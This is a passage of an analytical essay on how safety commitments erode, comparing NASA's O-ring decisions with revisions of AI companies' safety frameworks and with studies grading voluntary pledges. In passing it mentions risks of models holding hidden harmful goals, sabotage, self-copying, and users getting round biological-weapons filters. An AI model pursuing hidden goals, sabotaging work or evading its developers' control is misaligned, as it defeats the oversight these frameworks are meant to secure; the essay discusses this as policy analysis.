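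Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely, given the same facts, than those who were not, even when he told them to ignore it. Investigators may likewise see a steady drift towards disaster in decisions that looked reasonable at the time.

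Vaughan reconstructed the decisions in order, using what each person knew at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took the same approach. It said that Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette was possible only in hindsight, because a person who plays that game knows he may die. Each decision to launch had seemed correct when studied on its own.

This helps investigators avoid blaming people for failing to predict the future. But the selection problem remains, because Vaughan studied the O-rings only after they had failed. NASA flew with many other known defects, and most of them never caused an accident. If engineers accepted those defects by the same steps, normalisation of deviance might just be how people operate complicated machines, in safe organisations as well as dangerous ones.

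NASA's history provides a partial comparison. NASA sometimes grounded the shuttle for months when engineers found a defect that could obviously cause a disaster, such as faulty wiring or a cracked fuel duct. Budgets and schedules were under pressure then too, so pressure alone cannot explain why NASA tolerated damage to the O-rings and damage caused by foam. Engineers seem to have halted flights when the danger was clear but not when it was ambiguous. However, the comparison comes from the same reports, which were written after it was known which defects had killed people.

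A fair comparison would choose organisations before anyone knew which would have accidents. Researchers would record each organisation's safety standards at the start, then count every waiver, changed limit and overdue repair. The people classifying these changes should not know which organisations had accidents. Researchers would also have to count the times when an organisation noticed that its standards were slipping and restored them, which Vaughan says has been studied much less. Inquiries into the AI agent incidents of 2026 will need similar information about developers that had no incidents.

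Such a study would have to be large. If the yearly chance of a serious accident were 2 percent in organisations whose standards had slipped and 1 percent in the rest, researchers would need about 2,300 years of observation in each group, for example 230 organisations followed for ten years. That would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Airlines can collect evidence faster by putting trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record small errors and how crews deal with them. Researchers could count these errors instead of accidents, but they would first have to show that organisations with more errors also have more accidents.

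## How AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks

AI companies publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare an old version with a new one to see which promises the company dropped, what replaced them and when. Accident investigators had to use memos to reconstruct how NASA's standard for the O-rings weakened.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft for more capable ones. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public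 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic widened the exception for rivals in its safety framework. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2, of October 2024, required no emergency. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protection. Anthropic promised that if it lowered them, it would press the US government for regulation.

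Version 2 also relaxed some rules that Anthropic had failed to follow. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that a tight schedule produces rushed tests. NASA's engineers also had plausible reasons when they waived the requirement for a backup O-ring after tests showed that the backup might not work.

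Some early changes were better justified. Under Version 1, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help triggered ASL-3. Version 2 made this ability a reason for further evaluation instead, because Anthropic had concluded that the original threshold was too low to justify the stricter safeguards.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. On 14 May it exempted ASL-3 security from having to stop any sophisticated insider. The previous exemption covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, and much less from an employee stealing the weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard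 only eight days before it activated ASL-3 for the first time and had to meet it.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's own commitments are modest. It will keep ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, publish more about its models, and pursue a list of safety goals. The more demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. The table compares the earlier policy with version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

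| Subject | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model. | Anthropic must delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. |
| A careless rival | Anthropic may lower its safeguards. | Anthropic may proceed, but has to explain why the benefits justify the risk. |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A requirement at a later safety level | A recommendation to the industry |
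| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Required, but largely undefined | Public goals that do not bind the company |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

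A close race with one careless rival fits neither situation, yet close races are the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Even a mostly careful industry might not be enough. If Anthropic had five rivals in a close race, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being careful, all five would be careful only 33 percent of the time. Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and it expects to lack that evidence often.

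Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't achieve them, which is close to a promise not to let them erode. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters, meeting one of the goals three months early. It compared the system's results with those of outsiders it had paid to look for weaknesses.

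Risk Reports assess the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and from some that only its employees use. Anthropic must also acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant, even if rivals pose a similar risk. The *Risk Report* (2026) published in August rates the likelihood of each danger in words. It considers hidden harmful goals that a model has in every kind of situation very unlikely, but rates Anthropic's precautions as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have them. A company that had to pause whenever the risk was unacceptable would find such an assessment harder to publish.

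Outside review of these reports is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic slightly widened the scope for outside review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of its board, request a review and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction, as it had already done in its previous report. But it also reduced the number of employees who see the full reports, from all staff with regular security clearance to a required minimum of 200 people.

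### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has a model that can automate AI research, however dangerous its models may be in other ways. That duty therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic defines such a model, and the company has changed its definition several times.

| Version | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | It can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A second, higher threshold is a dramatic acceleration of progress. |
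| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but what counts is faster progress in AI capabilities. More productive researchers are not enough. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI capabilities are advancing at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely. |

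Anthropic's older policy required the company to explain, for any model that crossed the entry-level threshold, how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a version of the higher one. By then it had volunteered to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models, a commitment that preserved part of the protection.

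The July revision made the higher threshold harder to reach in one respect. If progress would fall to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restore it to that pace, the threshold is not crossed, even though researchers depend heavily on AI. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of a runaway process, and that a steady overall pace is poor evidence of one.

This distinction soon mattered, when METR published findings about Anthropic's pace in November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, reports that models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The first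 report compares Anthropic's pace with the previous year's, but the second could also be comparing it with how fast the company would go without AI. Only a rise in the overall pace could count towards Anthropic's threshold, and that pace would also have to exceed the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors that it may soon cross its threshold for AI self-improvement, though it had not found that any current model had crossed it. It was also considering another update to the policy, to preserve human control over the development of new models. Such an update could strengthen the policy, but if it also raised the threshold again, Anthropic would need unusually good evidence to convince others that the policy was stronger.

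### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models' ability to act on their own. The company promised to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that it still rated "critical".

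In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the main list of dangers in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A danger now qualifies for that list only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm is impossible with older tools and that it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research and removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion deserved at least a place on the research list, even if society has to provide part of the defence. OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that applied them, so it could not have announced the reason for removing persuasion beforehand.

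The revision also introduced a competitor clause. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must also announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than those in Anthropic's version 2, which did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than its rival. But if two companies had the same clause, each could move closer to the less careful company in the market while staying slightly more protective than it. Only the condition about overall risk prevents this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

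Other parts of the framework became clearer or stricter. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the framework's attention to models that turn against their developers while still in internal use. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of some specially trained versions of its models, without mentioning this in its list of changes.

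OpenAI has kept a commitment to "halt further development" of models above its highest threshold, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is stronger than anything in Anthropic's present policy because it does not depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI also writes the standard for ending the halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model with stronger safeguards that month. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting the framework after a security breach.

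Both companies have also written separate documents to satisfy new laws. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, remains the foundation. Anyone who wants to know what a company must do now has to read both documents, and the one the law covers may contain less.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In May 2024, Google DeepMind said in its first framework that it would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. That condition covers the whole framework, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses about competitors take effect only after a rival has crossed a threshold or released a dangerous model. Google DeepMind has also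 added protections, including a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

Meta's framework, published in February 2025, defines danger partly by comparison with other developers' models. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome and it could not reduce the risk. A model that gives terrorists the same help as one already on the market does not meet that condition, so another developer's careless release can raise Meta's threshold without any amendment to the framework. OpenAI's framework avoids this moving baseline.

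xAI's draft framework of February 2025 listed steps that the company "would" take if it learned of an imminent and serious harm, such as telling the police or shutting a system down. In the August 2025 version, a change of verbs that few people will notice made these steps optional.

### Bans on military use

Companies have also withdrawn promises about who may use AI and for what. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. They also cited years of experience with AI and its growth into a general-purpose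 technology. Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but international law allows many kinds of weapons.

OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons, and said it wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity for the US military. By the end of the year it had agreed to help the arms company Anduril defend against drones. Meta prohibited military use in the licence for its Llama models, then made an exception in November 2024 for American agencies and their contractors. Of the six ways to weaken a promise listed earlier, Google's change was a repeal and Meta's was an exemption.

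The companies have a serious argument that a blanket ban also excludes uses that can protect people, such as finding flaws in software or shooting down drones. But this doesn't explain why Google dropped its pledge on weapons completely instead of narrowing it to allow defensive uses.

A company can open its models to the military and still keep some limits, as Anthropic did. It made exceptions for government intelligence work in 2024, but in February 2026, the same month as version 3.0, it refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. These limits were narrower than a promise to pause. Keeping them meant refusing one customer, whereas a pause would have affected all of Anthropic's customers.

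### The case for weaker promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a detailed blog post, and Anthropic (2026) gave its own reasons in an announcement. They first argue that if crossing a threshold requires an extremely expensive safeguard or a pause, everyone at the company has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. On this view, outsiders can trust the company's account of the danger less when its promises are stricter.

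Tests for dangerous capabilities are often ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that someone could use the models to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were ambiguous too. By the time such a study ends, stronger models are available.

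Some of the safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND says the highest of its security levels for model weights, which would stop the most capable states from stealing the weights, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by defining its later safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It says this would have defeated the purpose of the policy, and that it preferred to change the promise openly before reaching those levels.

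Karnofsky and Anthropic also point out that the earlier rules worked where they were demanding but achievable. Anthropic built better filters because it needed them to comply with ASL-3, and other developers adopted similar frameworks. A target that staff believe is impossible does not motivate them in the same way, which is the reason for the Roadmap.

Their argument about rivals is more debatable. Anthropic contends that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe. In an invented case with three developers, the careful one has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and each of the others has a 5 percent chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.6 percent. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 9.75 percent. The pause would increase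 the overall risk only if it made the others more dangerous, in this example by raising the risk from each of them to about 6 percent.

So the argument holds only if a leading developer has considerable influence over its rivals and would lose it by pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that such influence exists. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that a company has more influence when it leads, and that its lead also speeds up the field. A pause might therefore slow the others down as well. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to know which is larger.

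### Broken trust

Amodei's account of recruitment supports the critics. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why. If the pause commitment was among those practices, some recruits gave up other jobs partly in return for it, and they cannot easily reverse that decision now that Anthropic has changed the policy. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union also drew on company frameworks when they wrote their rules. Kydland and Prescott described this problem, in which whoever makes a promise has already received most of the benefits by the time they have to keep it.

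Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was never absolute. Williams and Freund agree that the footnote made every commitment conditional in principle, but point out that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed this. They understand why some people now doubt the replacements. They also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to drop their own pause commitments without adding anything like Risk Reports.

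Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thinks version 3.0 is one of several decisions that contradict Anthropic's stated purpose. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the others include computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Calvin also says that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker document for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied that it had cost Anthropic money to support California's law, filter biological questions aggressively, delay a model called Mythos and refuse to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but suspects that Anthropic had little choice in several of them. They are evidence that the company cares about safety, but they don't replace a specific promise, because nobody outside the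 company could have relied on them in advance.

### GovAI's verdict and the problem of comparing with rivals

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own reasoning would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception for rivals when the time came. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They prefer the last option because they would rather have an honest policy than one that nobody will follow.

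Their preference rests partly on their view that Anthropic was already unlikely to pause. If they are right, the old promise protected people less than it seemed to, so removing it did little damage. But even a promise that was unlikely to be kept had some value. Williams and Freund note that a company that released a model in breach of its promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a Risk Report that admits a high risk will attract less attention.

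They also thought that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval for models above a certain capability. And they argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

Using the exception for rivals would have had its own drawback, because it would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing danger, even when that was untrue. Arguments about marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what others already pose, can mislead even when they are honest. Suppose ten companies release models in turn and each model increases the existing risk by a tenth. Every company can truthfully say that it added little, but the total risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

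Anthropic's current policy addresses part of this problem. It should make any rise in total risk public, although it doesn't prevent one. If the company uses marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also report the absolute risk, compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

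### Erosion or revision?

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment fails the test of new evidence. The company had learned that evaluations were ambiguous, some safeguards were extremely difficult and governments were slow to regulate. These problems made the promise harder to keep, but they don't show that the danger had fallen. On biological weapons, Anthropic had become less sure that the risk was low.

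Anthropic had given some notice, since the policy had always allowed for amendments and for competitors with weaker safeguards. But the competitor clause applied only if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic removed the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared but conceded in version 3 "has not yet arisen". The timing was also convenient, because two weeks earlier the company had said that it could hardly rule out having crossed the research threshold. Collingridge's dilemma is one innocent explanation for the timing.

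Anthropic does best on public explanation. It published its reasons and keeps its old policies online with a list of changes. It also published marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, but not of version 3.0, the most important one, perhaps because so little of the old wording was left. Under the definitions used here, dropping the pause commitment was erosion, though Anthropic announced it openly and partly offset it with better reporting. ASL-3 itself stayed in force, so the erosion was in the protection Anthropic had promised for more dangerous future models.

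Google's change to its weapons pledge and xAI's change of verbs are less justified, because neither company offered evidence that the danger had fallen. OpenAI's competitor clause is harder to classify. It has the same weakness as Eisenhower's condition for resuming nuclear tests, since a rival's carelessness does not make a model safer, but OpenAI at least has to announce when it uses the clause. The closest thing to a justified revision is Anthropic's 2024 decision that self-copying models did not need ASL-3, because it was at least based on a judgement about the danger. Anthropic relied mostly on its own reasoning for that judgement, while NIH had experiments to support its judgement about recombinant DNA.

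### Policies and practice

A company that weakens its safety policy may still act cautiously. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, although nothing in its policy required a pause. The Straits Times reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

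When Anthropic's shares began trading that month, Amodei said it would control the pace of its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe. This pledge resembles the promise the company had removed from its policy nine months earlier. But he made the new pledge in a speech, with no threshold, required safeguard or procedure for changing it, so outsiders would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

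A strict policy can also hide lax conduct. Outsiders know that Anthropic missed a deadline under version 1 because Anthropic told them. They rarely see how a company runs its tests, which results it discards or how its managers settle a doubtful case. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The threshold for automated research works only if the company notices that its progress has accelerated. According to UA.News, Anthropic has told investors that it did not always notice this immediately.

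## Studies of whether voluntary pledges are kept

Outsiders cannot tell from a published policy whether a company keeps its promises. Several groups have studied this, and their findings depend heavily on what they measured. A researcher can grade the text of a promise, the evidence a company publishes about keeping it, the company's actual conduct, or the harm to other people. The main studies of AI companies grade mostly the text and the published evidence. Studies of a voluntary programme in the chemical industry could also measure harm, because American law required factories to report their pollution.

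### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the request of the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company earned a point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met it. Leaks and press reports did not count.

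The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged about 40.

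Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 percent, but their company scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies got no points. Some of them hardly develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them. Others may have good security but prefer not to reveal details that could help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security.

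The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated content, is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to label and received full marks. Those marks were worth 13 percentage points of a company's overall score. The scoring was also generous where a company's conduct was mixed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

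Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76 percent of them before discussing the rest. Since each indicator had only two possible scores, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments are vague. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy".

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, so a score of zero can mean that a company broke its word or that it kept its word without publishing evidence. The study also had no comparison group, such as companies that never signed. Some companies would have tested their models and published the results without any pledge, and we can't tell how many.

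### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, graded the text of the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs itself. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 percent, if it did not mention the subject, to 100 percent. Firm commitments, such as "we will", scored higher than tentative ones, such as "we may consider".

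Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. SaferAI calls it aspirational, and the industries it comes from had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. For governance alone it would score 75 percent, against a median of 20. Banks and nuclear plants worked out long ago how to use risk officers and internal audits,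 and an AI company could borrow these arrangements. For risk analysis it would score only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyse AI risks well.

The 54 percent figure weakens the excuse that stronger promises are impossible, but it doesn't prove they are practical. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot because it doesn't expect to have to act on the promise soon.

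SaferAI also has a stake in its own standard, which it took from earlier work co-written by one of its staff. It discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Advice from SaferAI would help a company score well on SaferAI's criteria.

Stelling and colleagues took each company's framework at face value and did not assess whether any company kept its promises, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent does not mean that it kept a third of them. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share such results. This omission did not affect xAI's score. Anthropic's score is out of date, because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which still contained the pause commitment.

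### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included safety frameworks, test results, lawsuits, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

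Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, whereas OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of models above its "Critical" threshold, although a clause about competitors lets it adjust the safeguards it requires.

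The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, so it is not a neutral judge. It organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators and endorsing the 2025 statement is another, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls themselves.

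These objections matter most for grades based on judgement, such as the panel's view that no company has an adequate plan for controlling AI more capable than people. The finding about pause pledges is less affected because anyone can check it by reading the old and new policies.

### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares the scores of companies that appear in at least two of these studies and either develop leading models or belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

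| Company | Wang and colleagues: public evidence | Stelling and colleagues: text of the framework | Future of Life Institute: experts' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

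The largest disagreement is about Meta. Stelling and colleagues place it slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute grades it well below. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on their safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes in more detail how a model could cause a catastrophe and how the company will monitor models after release, while the wording of Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. The other two ratings also include safety research and published test results, where Google DeepMind does better.

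Some of the difference comes from judgement. The institute used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, but its own reviewers assigned the grades. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. They also looked at later evidence, and companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime.

The differences between the top-scoring companies are too small to mean much. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator out of 30 in the White House study, and SaferAI's scores for the two companies are one percentage point apart.

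### Why a low score does not show decline

The White House study measured each company only once, so it cannot show whether companies kept their promises better in 2023 than in 2024. A company that scores 40 percent today may have risen from 20 percent two years ago or fallen from 60. The study shows only that by the end of 2024 many companies had published little evidence of keeping their promises.

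Two scores show a trend only if the researchers measured the same thing in the same way. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, considered all of a company's public documents, but the later ones cover only its framework, so a company's score could change without any change in its policy. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its indicators the same from one edition of its index to the next, and xAI fell from a D in the previous edition to an F in this one. But between the two editions, the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents and recruited another reviewer, and xAI stopped answering the survey. The lower grade alone therefore doesn't establish that xAI's conduct got worse, though it may well have, since the reviewers criticised the company for reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

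A steady grade can also hide a decline. Anthropic got a C+ in both editions, although it dropped its pause commitment between them. Because the grade is a broad average, better reporting can offset the loss of a company's most demanding promise.

A better method is to score the old and new versions of the same policy by the same criteria. Stelling and colleagues did this when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and several scores fell. A lower score shows that the promise became weaker, but not whether the change was justified.

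### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Two promises by AI companies were specific enough for outsiders to argue about whether they had been kept. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

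Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

After five US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Sam Altman said the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. The original pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, which would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI grew. If capacity had grown tenfold, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would have been only 2 percent of the new total. Altman's version grows with the company, but it is looser because "safety work" can include testing and filtering that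 OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell its products.

The original promise was also unclear about timing. OpenAI had four years to keep it, and a team that starts small might reasonably use most of its share near the end. The complaints of May 2024 therefore do not prove a breach, but they do show that the people the promise was meant to benefit could not get what they thought it guaranteed. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter, so nobody outside the company can check either version.

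### xAI's limit on dishonesty

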